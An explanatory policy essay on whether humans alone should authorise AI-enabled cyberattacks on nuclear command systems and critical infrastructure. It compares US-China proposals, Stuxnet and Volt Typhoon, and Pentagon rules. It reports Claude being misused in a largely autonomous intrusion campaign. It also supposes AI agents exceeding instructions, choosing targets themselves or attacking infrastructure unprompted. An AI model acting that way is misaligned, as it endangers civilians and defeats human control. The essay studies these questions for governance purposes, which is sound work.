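# Should humans alone decide on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems and critical infrastructure?

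## What does it mean for a person to decide on a cyberattack?

A cyberattack uses computers to disrupt, damage or destroy something. Governments have used such attacks against industrial plants, companies and public services, and US officials believe that China keeps hidden access to American power and water systems in case of war. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps and choose their own actions, can do a growing part of this work. This raises the question of whether a machine should ever have the power to start an attack by itself, especially an attack on the systems that control nuclear weapons or on the infrastructure that a society depends on. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, said that humans alone should have the authority to "initiate" such attacks, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style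 safeguards for AI risks*.

In US nuclear policy, the meaning of "decide" is fairly clear. In 2022 the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to "initiate and terminate" the use of nuclear weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Only the president can make that decision, as Dumbacher explains in *Who Can Start Nuclear War*. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the launch order comes at the end of a long process in which many systems shape what the president believes. But that process ends with one person giving an order and crews carrying it out, and the other side's satellites can see the result within minutes. So when presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control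 over the decision to use nuclear weapons, it was fairly clear which decision they meant.

A cyberattack need not have a single point at which someone decides to attack. The attackers usually have to get inside the other country's systems long before they do any harm. Several teams may share the work, and the harm may come from code that nobody controls any longer. So we have to specify which decision we mean before we can say whether a human should make it.

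### The systems at stake

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures through which leaders detect attacks and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The American system has more than 250 components. Cortino and Murphy (2026) describe it in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* as a patchwork that successive governments built over decades.

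A nuclear command system works roughly in sequence. For early warning, satellites detect the heat of a missile soon after liftoff, and ground radars then track its flight. The US military combines at least two kinds of sensor that rely on different physical principles, so that a fault in one should not by itself look like an attack. The warning reaches command posts through telephone lines, undersea cables, satellites and aircraft, and part of this network is commercial. The president then confers with advisers and decides, with support from a command centre in the Pentagon and from flying command posts in case those on the ground do not survive. Finally, the order has to reach missile silos, bombers in the air and submarines under water.

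A nuclear command system must ensure that weapons always work when the president orders their use and never go off otherwise. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, calls these requirements positive and negative control. A cyberattack could damage either one. If it cut the link to the submarines, a valid order might not arrive. If it put false data into the warning system, a president might order a launch in response to an attack that never happened.

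The boundary of NC3 is harder to define. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and Shanahan points to a far larger number of ordinary military networks and sensors that feed into the nuclear enterprise or could do so. The boundary is even less clear in some other nuclear-armed states. Some satellites carry messages for both nuclear and conventional forces, which specialists call entanglement. An officer who approves an attack on an enemy's conventional communications may therefore also be approving an attack on its nuclear communications without knowing it, and so without having decided to attack them.

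The boundaries of critical infrastructure are even vaguer. The term covers systems whose failure would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, water, finance, health care and transport, but people list different systems depending on their purpose. Sisson refers to "strategically important" infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, who published proposals alongside Sisson's, names energy, finance and health care. An organisation's size is a poor guide to its importance. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reports that US agencies investigated a long series of Chinese intrusions and found that some victims were small organisations with weak defences that served larger organisations or important places. A town's water company,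 for example, can be strategically important if it serves a nearby naval base.

### From the choice of a target to the end of an attack

Somebody has to choose the target of a cyberattack. Deciding which country to attack, which of its systems, and for what purpose is a political matter, but a machine could do much of the work of selecting specific targets. Suppose a government wants to be able to slow a rival's mobilisation. A minister could name three ports, or could give an AI agent the general aim and let it compare several hundred ports, railways and power companies and pick the most promising. The minister gives an instruction in both cases, but chooses the targets only in the first.

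Then the attackers have to gain access, and people have already handed much of that work to AI. In November 2025 Anthropic, the US company that makes the AI model Claude, reported that Chinese operators had used Claude to target 30 companies and government agencies around the world. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes this as the first known large-scale campaign to run with minimal human involvement. The think tank was at least as worried about campaigns that no AI company could notice (CNAS 2026).

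The next decision is to stay in the network. Pre-positioning means gaining and keeping hidden access to a system in order to be able to disrupt it later. The best-known case is Volt Typhoon, Western investigators' name for a hacking group they attribute to the Chinese state. China denies involvement. In February 2024 CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI reported that the group had got into the networks of several US infrastructure organisations, mainly in communications, energy, transport and water, on the mainland and on the Pacific island of Guam, where the US has large military bases. It had kept its access to some of those networks for at least five years. It did very little there, but returned to the same organisations repeatedly over years to make sure that its access still worked. In one confirmed case it had reached a system that controls physical equipment and could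 have reached another.

Pre-positioning is thus a decision that someone has to keep renewing, and different people may make different parts of it. According to the security company Dragos, a second group specialises in breaking into utilities and then hands the access to Volt Typhoon (*Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*, The Record). If that is right, one team gains access and another maintains it, and a third could carry out any attack. An AI agent could take over any of these roles, and it might be best suited to maintaining access, which consists of routine checks over a very long time.

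Most people would take "attacking" to mean triggering the effect. A person can do this with a command, but can also set a date, specify a condition under which the code will act, or leave the timing to an agent's judgement. The last three are forms of delegation, because the person hands over the decision in advance, within limits that may be tight or loose. Even a person who gives the command on the spot may not know much about what will follow. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, counts the difficulty of predicting effects among the reasons cyber operations have rarely had the broad and lasting consequences that theorists expected. Someone who approves disabling one substation may unknowingly be approving the loss of a hospital's power as well.

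Deciding on a cyberattack also includes deciding whether to stop it, which is easy to forget because discussions of authority focus on initiating attacks. The Morris worm of 1988, a program designed only to copy itself, reached about a tenth of the computers then on the internet. NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine in 2017 that Western governments attribute to Russia, did billions of dollars of damage around the world. In both cases, people launched the program but did not control what it did afterward. To stop an attack, a person must know what it is doing and have a way to reach it, but an attacker who wants to stay hidden has good reasons to avoid such a connection.

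Until now, people have made most of these decisions, or at least written the code that carried them out. AI may take over all of these decisions at the same time. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the same Washington think tank, foresees AI systems that conduct an entire cyberattack at machine speed.

### Espionage or preparation

Cyber espionage differs in principle from a cyberattack because it only takes information, and states have long spied on each other without treating it as an act of war. But a spy and a saboteur need to do almost the same things. Both must get into the network, stay hidden, learn how it is structured and keep a way back in. They differ in what they intend to do with the access, and the victim cannot tell that by examining the network.

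Investigators therefore have to infer intention from behaviour. In May 2023 Microsoft judged with medium confidence that Volt Typhoon was building the means to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis, as Bamber and Shelley (2026) recount in *Major Cyber Incident*. Nine months later the US agencies had "high confidence" in a similar conclusion. Their main reasons were that the targets were a poor fit for ordinary intelligence work and that the group behaved oddly for a spy. Private companies that had watched it reported that it explored the networks and gathered passwords but did not take data. This is good circumstantial evidence, but not everybody classifies the case the same way. Bamber and Shelley, who write for a European database of cyber incidents, call it a long-running espionage campaign that others assessed to be pre-positioning, and they list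 data theft as part of the incident.

Newer findings complicate the inference further. Dragos reports that in 2025 the group moved on to equipment connected to the physical machinery and stole sensor readings and operating data from it. Spies also steal data, but a water plant's operating data is useful mainly to someone who wants to run the plant or break it, so Dragos interprets the theft as planning for precise disruption. US officials say the same targets are excellent for gathering intelligence and would also allow an adversary to shut off power or close ports (McLaughlin, 2026, *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers*).

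Officials disagree even on whether the Volt Typhoon campaign worked. Kristina Walter of the NSA said the hackers had "really failed" to keep their access, in TechRadar's *NSA says Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*. But The Washington Times (2026) noted that by May 2026 a CISA web page described Chinese pre-positioning as successful, and the head of Dragos thinks some compromised sites will never be found. The more recent evidence favours the more pessimistic view, though Walter may well have been right about the intrusions the agencies had found.

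One option is to judge an intrusion by where it occurs rather than by the intruder's intention. Vish (2026), in *Cyber Redlines and China*, argues that the United States should treat mere presence as unacceptable in civilian systems that have no espionage value and that an intruder could use only to harm civilians. This helps because a victim can establish presence but can only guess at purpose. However, whether a system has espionage value is open to dispute. A government caught inside a power company could reply, perhaps truthfully, that it wanted to know how much electricity a nearby base consumes.

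A rule requiring humans to decide on cyberattacks runs into problems however it defines the start of an attack. If only triggering an effect counts, an AI agent could break into a power grid, map it and stay there for years without breaking the rule, even though the victim would see an intruder one step away from doing damage. If gaining access also counts, the rule covers much ordinary espionage, which neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to give up or slow down to get human approval.

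### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of military AI sort human involvement into three kinds. A human is in the loop if the system has to wait for a person to approve each action. A human is on the loop if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop if nobody plays any part once the system is running. If the person does nothing, the attack goes ahead when they are on the loop but not when they are in it.

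The terms used to describe human control were developed for physical weapons. Cortino and Murphy define "human in the loop" to mean that humans are the responsible decision-makers on the use of lethal force, which describes a missile strike adequately but fits a cyberattack on a bank poorly. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the US government objected that the phrase obscures how autonomous systems really work, since many weapons in common use already involve very little human interaction. The phrase also may not mean the same thing in translation. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the experts in the US-Chinese dialogue to which Sisson belongs found it necessary to write two parallel glossaries of AI terms, one from each side. A rival term, "meaningful human control", has been criticized as vague, for example in Just Security's *Embedded Human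 Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*.

Cyberattacks add another source of confusion, because "each act" can refer to things of very different size. A head of government may approve a campaign to acquire the ability to disrupt a rival's ports and use it if war breaks out. A commander may approve a target, such as the company that runs one port. An operator may approve a single act, such as switching off the cranes tonight. Suppose the head of government approves the campaign and an AI agent does all the rest. An official and a critic could agree on these facts and still disagree about whether a human was in the loop. The official could say in good faith that one was, since nothing would have happened without that approval. The critic could say with equal justification that the human was out of the loop, since nobody knew which port would stop working, or when.

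The levels also differ in what they require. A leader can approve a campaign once, after a long meeting. Approving every act would require a person at the keyboard throughout, perhaps for thousands of small steps, most of them harmless on their own. It would also require a connection to the code while it runs, as would keeping a human on the loop, and sometimes there is no such connection.

### Stuxnet

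The standard example is Stuxnet, malicious software discovered in 2010 after it had destroyed centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Most researchers and journalists attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it. People chose the plant, wrote the code to fit its machinery, and released it. After that the code worked alone, because the computers that ran the centrifuges had no connection to the internet and its makers could not count on sending further orders. It spread from one computer to another, including many far from Natanz, but left physical equipment alone unless it found the arrangement of machines it was built to attack. It then began the damage without waiting for a person to approve it.

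Whether Stuxnet would have met a rule that humans must initiate attacks depends on what "initiate" means. Sisson's own proposal concerns the United States and China, and a uranium plant is not a nuclear command system, so the case is useful here only for testing that word. If "initiate" means releasing the weapon, Stuxnet clearly met the rule, because humans approved the campaign and the target. If it means setting off the damaging act, Stuxnet did not meet the rule. Better procedures could not have changed that because there was no dependable connection to the code, so the rule would have prohibited the operation.

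The first reading has some merit. Before releasing the code, its makers had settled what it would do on finding its target, and they left it no discretion. One can fairly call the damage a human decision that took effect late, as when someone sets a timer. But much can happen between release and effect. The two governments might have reached an agreement with Iran in the meantime, or the Iranians might have put the same machinery to a different use. The code could not take such news into account, as a person launching the attack at that moment could have.

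If an AI agent replaced that fixed code and was told to slow Iran's uranium enrichment, a human would still release it, so the rule would again be satisfied on the first reading. But the agent might attack the plant's electricity supply instead of the centrifuges, even though that supply may also serve a town. It might also attack in the middle of a crisis because the defenders were busy elsewhere. Its makers would have decided that there should be an attack, but very little else about it. A rule that covers only who must initiate an attack would treat this case the same as Stuxnet. To distinguish the two, the rule would have to specify how much a person must decide beforehand about the target, effect and timing.

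## What has been proposed, and by whom?

The main proposals do not specify how much a person must decide beforehand. The most recent ones are based on a principle about launching nuclear weapons, where it is fairly clear who decides what, and when. Between 2022 and 2026, officials and then scholars applied that principle to cyberattacks. They changed the wording as they did so, and small changes in wording make a large difference to what a rule would forbid.

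### A principle about nuclear launch

Pranay Vaddi, formerly the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that fears about giving nuclear decisions to machines are not new. He cites Perimeter, or Dead Hand, a system the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to get a launch order to its missiles even if an attack had killed its leaders. He also recalls that people who worked on nuclear weapons asked why nuclear policy should deal with AI at all, when they already had plenty of practical problems, such as how many more weapons the United States needed.

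In the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), which sets out US nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised in a single sentence to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions on nuclear use. The promise therefore covers the warning data the president sees and the transmission of the launch order, as well as the order itself. The sentence comes at the end of a passage on accidental and unauthorised launches, after assurances that US missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert and that the country does not rely on launching while under attack. The Pentagon was describing the safety of its own arsenal, and the promise did not limit what the United States might do to another country's nuclear command system.

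In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the State Department presented a political declaration on military AI that invited other countries to adopt the same standard. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* quotes its nuclear clause, which again covered actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions. By 1 November 2023, 32 states had endorsed the declaration, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). But the final text left out the nuclear clause, and China did not endorse the declaration.

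Beijing was slow to make any such promise. The Pentagon had already complained in the 2022 review of little progress in getting China to discuss crisis management. In early May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly asked China and Russia to match the commitment to human control that the United States, Britain and France had made. Less than two weeks later, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for their governments' first talks on AI, which produced no commitment on nuclear weapons. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that the talks covered the technology's risks and global governance.

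That commitment came six months later, when Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese foreign ministry's account, printed beside the American one in Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), is almost identical on this point. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before, according to the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Only the American readout adds that both leaders stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly, so the sentence on nuclear weapons is the one commitment about military AI that both governments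 put in writing.

The Lima statement covers less than the American promise of 2022, because it concerns only the decision to use nuclear weapons and omits the actions that inform that decision or carry it out. This omission matters greatly for cyberattacks. If an American AI agent, without orders from anyone, put false data into China's early-warning system, Xi would still decide whether to launch. Both countries would therefore have kept to the statement, even though a machine had shaped what Xi believed. Shanahan has a similar worry about AI inside a country's own command system. He calls the consensus encouraging but nonbinding, and thinks it draws attention away from the risk that AI will give leaders false confidence in their information.

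At the same meeting, Biden raised "deep concerns" about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian critical infrastructure. In the Chinese account, Xi said that no evidence supported this "irrational claim" and that China was itself a target. This dispute makes it harder to extend the nuclear principle to cyberattacks. Both governments admit to having nuclear weapons and can discuss who would order their use. A government that denies carrying out cyberattacks can still promise that only humans will order them, but it can hardly explain how its officials do so.

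### How the idea reached cyberattacks

Much of the work to extend the principle took place outside government. Since October 2019, Brookings and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security, in which non-officials hold talks meant to inform their governments. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues. Andrew Forrest, a Brookings donor, told an audience there that the dialogue began with a conversation in the late 2010s about his fear of an AI arms race "way more dangerous than nuclear" (Brookings, 2025).

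Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides a crisis caused by military AI into initiation, action, effect and response. The cause may be a technical failure or a government's intentional, accidental or unauthorised use of AI to disrupt or destroy something. The other country sees only what the machine does and the effects. Her main concern is harm to civilians, which helps to explain why she later included infrastructure alongside nuclear systems.

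Three other members of the dialogue responded to her in the same publication. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief for much of the Biden administration, suggested eight measures he thought worth exploring. One was to add to the Lima statement a promise by both countries "not to use AI to interfere with" each other's NC3. Another was a pledge that a human must authorise any use of weapons when American and Chinese forces meet in peacetime, for example when a fighter intercepts a plane. Kahl thus suggested requiring a human decision for encounters at sea and in the air, but keeping AI out of attacks on NC3 altogether.

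The two Chinese respondents both called for "red lines" but meant different things by the term. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua wanted the major powers to agree on uses of military AI that are strictly off limits. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, wanted governments to mark out clearly the sensitive areas where cooperation is not feasible, so that they can cooperate elsewhere. Xi had used the term in a third sense in Lima, for Taiwan and three other matters on which the United States must not challenge China. An American who hears a Chinese colleague call NC3 a red line should therefore ask whether the colleague means that attacks on it should be banned or that it is not open for discussion.

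By June 2026, Sun was suggesting that the two countries extend the nuclear principle to "other strategic systems with high deterrence potential". He did not name the systems, but thought Track II talks could begin to define them. He also hoped that Britain, France and Russia would adopt the original principle. But he advised against rushing into substantive military talks, because both sides are secretive about strategic weapons and have little trust in each other. Some Americans wanted to move faster. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, CNAS (2026) had urged him to reaffirm human control and to let experts from both governments start working on AI in nuclear operations.

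Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon, researchers at the think tank IAPS, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that cyber agents are a new kind of threat that existing laws and policies did not anticipate. According to IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs*, they want governments to build technical defences, restore institutions they have let weaken, and establish new international norms.

### The papers of September 2026

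Sisson and Jiang published their proposals as separate papers in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, one from an American perspective and one from a Chinese perspective. Their recommendations differ. The papers came out in the second week of September 2026, judging by the date of The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, when Trump and Xi were about to meet in Washington.

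Sisson recommends that humans alone have the authority to initiate an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or on its strategically important infrastructure. The Straits Times reports that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under an intruder's control. The country under attack might then struggle to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered, perhaps with only minutes to decide.

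Her rule would prohibit only attacks that no human started. Either country's president could still order an AI agent to attack the other's nuclear command system. Governments should find the rule relatively easy to accept, since few want their software to start a conflict on its own. But it only partly addresses her worries, because an agent launched by a human can malfunction or exceed its instructions just as easily as one that launched itself. How much the rule reduces that danger depends on how narrowly the human defines the attack, which the rule doesn't specify.

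The rule would make accidental attacks rarer if governments kept it, but it could also make them harder to excuse, which Sisson would not want. If Beijing believed that only humans in Washington could start such an attack, it would have less reason to expect one by mistake, but more reason to think that Washington had ordered any that occurred. Jiang's proposed military hotline for AI incidents would matter more under such a rule, because a government could use it to say that an attack was unauthorised.

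Jiang proposes explicit red lines to prevent AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. This presents both the Lima principle and its extension as things AI must never do by itself. He also proposes protections for infrastructure, naming energy, finance and health care. These could mean a ban on autonomous attacks, like Sisson's, or a much broader ban on all attacks. They might also mean little more than restraint.

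He also wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Jiang writes in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* that researchers must study how armed forces use AI before they can define what the standard means in practice. A rule for two governments would not bind private technology companies, and Jiang asks for more study of them because weaknesses in their networks could spread to nuclear facilities.

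Sisson's sentence groups nuclear command systems with infrastructure, but the two need different arguments. The case for including nuclear command systems follows quite directly from the Lima principle. If a human must decide whether to launch, a machine should not be free to corrupt what that human sees or to cut off the order. Banks and water companies have no such connection to nuclear launch, so the case for including them depends on how much an attack would harm civilians and whether the victim would retaliate. These are good reasons, but they also apply to many other kinds of attack, so they do not establish where the list of protected infrastructure should end.

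### The rival wordings

Some proposals would restrict these attacks no matter who orders them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, proposed in 2014 that states put nuclear command systems off limits to all cyberattacks. American and Chinese experts made a similar argument in a 2021 study led by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing in March 2024, leading Chinese and Western AI scientists instead proposed that no AI system should be able to autonomously carry out a cyberattack that causes serious financial losses or equivalent harm.

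| Proposal | Who decides | Which targets | Which tools | What stays allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Humans | None; it concerns the use of nuclear weapons | Nuclear weapons | Every kind of cyberattack |
| Sisson, 2026 | Humans alone may initiate | The other country's NC3 and strategically important infrastructure | AI-enabled cyberattacks | Any attack that a human initiates |
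| Jiang, 2026 | AI may not attack by itself | Nuclear command systems, with protections for energy, finance and health care | Autonomous AI | Attacks on nuclear command systems that a human decides on |
| Kahl | Nobody may order it | Each other's NC3 | AI | Attacks on NC3 without AI; all attacks on infrastructure |
| IDAIS Beijing, 2024 | AI may not carry out the attack by itself | Any, if the harm is serious | All AI systems, civilian or military | Attacks that people carry out; minor attacks |
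| Danzig, 2014; Carnegie-led study, 2021 | Nobody may order it | NC3 | All | Attacks on infrastructure; espionage, unless the ban covers all intrusion |

The proposals differ on whether a president should be allowed to order an AI agent to disable a rival's nuclear communications. Sisson and Jiang would allow it because a human made the decision. Kahl would not, because the tool is AI, and neither would Danzig, because of the target. The scientists in Beijing would probably also object if the harm were serious, since their red line applies to attacks that AI carries out, regardless of who starts them.

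If an agent with orders to defend a network decides by itself to shut down a strategically important foreign power company, that breaks Sisson's rule, but Kahl's pledge does not apply. If a government attacked a nuclear command system with fixed code like Stuxnet's, only the total ban would clearly forbid it, because Sisson's rule covers AI-enabled attacks and Stuxnet acted alone for months without AI.

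Kahl's pledge has the advantage that nobody has to establish who decided what, only that the attacker used AI. But Kahl points out that it is extremely difficult to observe whether a military system contains AI, and that offensive cyber tools are likely to exist in civilian networks as well as military ones. The pledge will also cover more attacks over time, because AI now helps with so much programming and intelligence work that a cyberattack prepared entirely without it may soon be rare. The pledge would then amount to Danzig's total ban, and a government that signed it as a modest measure would have given up more than it intended.

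For nuclear command systems, a total ban on cyberattacks may be the better outcome. A leader who loses contact with the country's submarines has reason to panic whether a general or a program cut the link, so a rule about what can be attacked fits the danger better than a rule about who decides. But under a total ban, governments would have to give up attacks that their military planners might want in a war, whereas Sisson asks them only to keep a person in charge. A total ban is even less realistic for infrastructure, since armed forces have long treated some power stations, ports and railways as wartime targets. A rule requiring human authority may be the most the two countries would accept there.

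### What the wordings leave open

All the rules about "attacks" leave room for espionage. An AI agent could enter a nuclear command network, copy what it found and leave without breaking Sisson's rule or Jiang's. Kahl's word, "interfere", is a little broader, but only reading messages does not obviously interfere with them. The Chinese and American experts may have avoided the subject for good reason, because intelligence about the other side's nuclear forces can reassure a government that no attack is coming.

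Pre-positioning is a greater gap, because it brings an intruder so close to doing damage. A rule about initiating attacks may not cover it at all. Kahl's pledge might cover hidden access to NC3, if that counts as interference, but not access to a power grid. A victim that finds an intruder in its grid can be somewhat reassured that a human must approve the last step, but not by much if that approval could take seconds.

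Sisson's rule is also narrow in geographical scope. It protects only "the other country", so Washington or Beijing could let an AI agent attack a third country's infrastructure without breaking the rule. That leaves out Japan and South Korea, where large US bases depend on local power and water. Adding Taiwan would be difficult, because Beijing considers the island part of China and would hardly accept a text that treated its power grid as another country's. Yet Taiwan is perhaps where a war between the two powers is most likely to begin. Sun suggested bringing in Britain, France and Russia, which would help with nuclear command systems, but his suggestion was about the decision to use nuclear weapons, not about cyberattacks.

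The word "initiate" is also as ambiguous here as in the case of Stuxnet. Sisson's earlier model of a crisis doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because its "initiation" phase contains the cause of the crisis, including technical failures that nobody decided on. Jiang's phrase "autonomously attacking" is ambiguous too whenever an agent picks the target in a campaign that a general has approved. Kahl suggested that the two countries agree on what counts as an intentional, accidental or unauthorised disruption. Agreeing on these definitions would be a useful start, because each side would have to say whose approval makes an act intentional.

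The wordings also do not specify which humans may decide, whereas US nuclear policy names the president. Under a rule that requires only that "humans" decide, a junior operator could approve an attack on a nuclear command system. If the purpose is to make such attacks as deliberate as a nuclear launch, the two countries would have to name the office that must approve them.

### What the governments said after Shenzhen

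Neither government had publicly endorsed the two papers when they appeared, but Trump and Xi had agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an official dialogue on AI. In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, and the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

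The main American account of what they agreed there comes from a television interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that "no major military operation" should start without human involvement. He seems to have thought of these as the same promise, but they differ widely in scope. A rule about any military decision would cover an operator's choice of which computer to enter next, while a rule about major operations might apply to very little short of war. All three versions are also weaker than Sisson's proposal that humans have sole authority, because an officer who only watches an agent's attack on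 a screen is still "involved" in it.

None of these formulations mentions cyberattacks, NC3 or infrastructure. Bessent did talk about AI-based attacks in the interview, but as a reason to compete with China. He said such attacks come from Chinese models and the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Trump told reporters he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He also told Fox News he was open to reasonable regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

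The Chinese account is vaguer. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi urged this, but Trump may not have agreed to it, and the sentence does not mention military decisions. Chinese officials have been more specific elsewhere. In March a defence ministry spokesman said that all relevant weapon systems must remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so the remark was partly a criticism of Washington. China's disarmament ambassador said much the same about weapons at a UN meeting in June. Neither statement makes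 clear whether a program that can switch off a power grid counts as a weapon.

Press reports of the Shenzhen agreement rely on Bessent's television interview and cite no joint text. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Each government published nearly the same sentence in its own name after Lima, whereas the evidence that China accepted a rule about military decisions at Shenzhen comes mainly from this interview with an American minister. The agreement may well be real, but it would be hard to hold Beijing to it.

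The US military was meanwhile moving toward more autonomy. On 30 September, seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. The command could comply with Bessent's version of the agreement as long as a human was involved in its major operations. It is uncertain whether a cyberattack would count as one. Blacking out a region during a war presumably would, but pre-positioning in the same power grid during peacetime probably would not. If an intelligence agency did the pre-positioning instead of the armed forces, the two governments might not regard it as military at all.

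## What do current laws and military rules require?

The US military has a policy on human judgment in the use of autonomous weapons, but it does not apply to cyberattacks. The Pentagon issued the policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its list of exclusions begins with autonomous and semi-autonomous "cyberspace capabilities".

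### The exclusion in Directive 3000.09

The exclusion depends on the tool used, not the harm caused. The directive covers "non-lethal" and "non-kinetic" force as well as bombs and bullets. Its standard of human judgment would apply to an autonomous weapon that disabled a radar station with a burst of microwaves, but not to an AI agent that disabled the same station through its software.

Some of the Pentagon's requirements for autonomous weapons would suit cyberattacks well, though cyberattacks are exempt from them. An autonomous weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Operators must be able to see its status and switch it off. Most new autonomous weapons that could attack people also need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three before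 the forces receive them. If the Pentagon applied these requirements to AI agents, somebody would have to set the limits of an attack in advance. Code like Stuxnet, which had no dependable connection to its makers, could not get an operator's input during an attack. But such code could be built to stop, and Stuxnet was programmed to stop spreading after a set date.

In 2012 the exclusion covered "cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* attributed it to the military's wish to launch operations faster, respond to threats in real time and make up for a shortage of specialists. It cited Plan X, a Pentagon programme to build a command system for cyber operations. The programme's managers had asked companies how planners could mark actions for the system to carry out "without operator monitoring", and how a mission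 could continue if communications failed. Plan X shows that the Pentagon wanted this kind of autonomy, but not that it wrote the exclusion for that reason.

In 2023, Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters that the department saw no need to add cyber systems to its autonomous weapons policy because several other policies already governed them (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*). That may be true, but outsiders can hardly check it because the most important of those policies are classified. Human Rights Watch (2023) found that the revision did not radically change the 2012 policy and called it inadequate even for the weapons it covers.

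Deleting the exclusion alone would have a limited effect, because the Pentagon has never defined the "appropriate" level of human judgment. The US government told the United Nations in 2018 that this level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of a single weapon. The Congressional Research Service explains that the standard requires human involvement in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. A general who had approved only the overall campaign could argue that this met the standard.

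The directive's definitions are more helpful. A weapon is semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, and autonomous if it selects targets itself. The Pentagon's examples of such groups include a particular formation of enemy tanks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* asks whether a swarm of drones may hunt for single tanks nearby if the formation has scattered by the time the drones arrive. An AI agent carrying out a cyberattack would often face the same question. An operator might select one port company, and the agent might then find that the company's cranes depend on a supplier's network, which also serves a hospital.

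On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The deadline fell in early September, but the 2023 text is still the latest version publicly known. A newer one could exist, because the law requires the Pentagon only to notify the defence committees of Congress of changes within 30 days, not to publish them. Trump's order does not mention the cyber exclusion. It requires the update to respect "the chain of command", which it defines as a succession of individuals, so an AI agent probably could not be part of it.

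The same order may have removed a rule that did cover cyberattacks. It rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had barred agencies from taking the human out of the loop for actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. It had also required extra testing and oversight for malicious software that used AI to rewrite its own code without human oversight, if the software might spread by itself or disrupt critical infrastructure. Trump ordered a replacement policy and a classified annex, which may contain similar rules.

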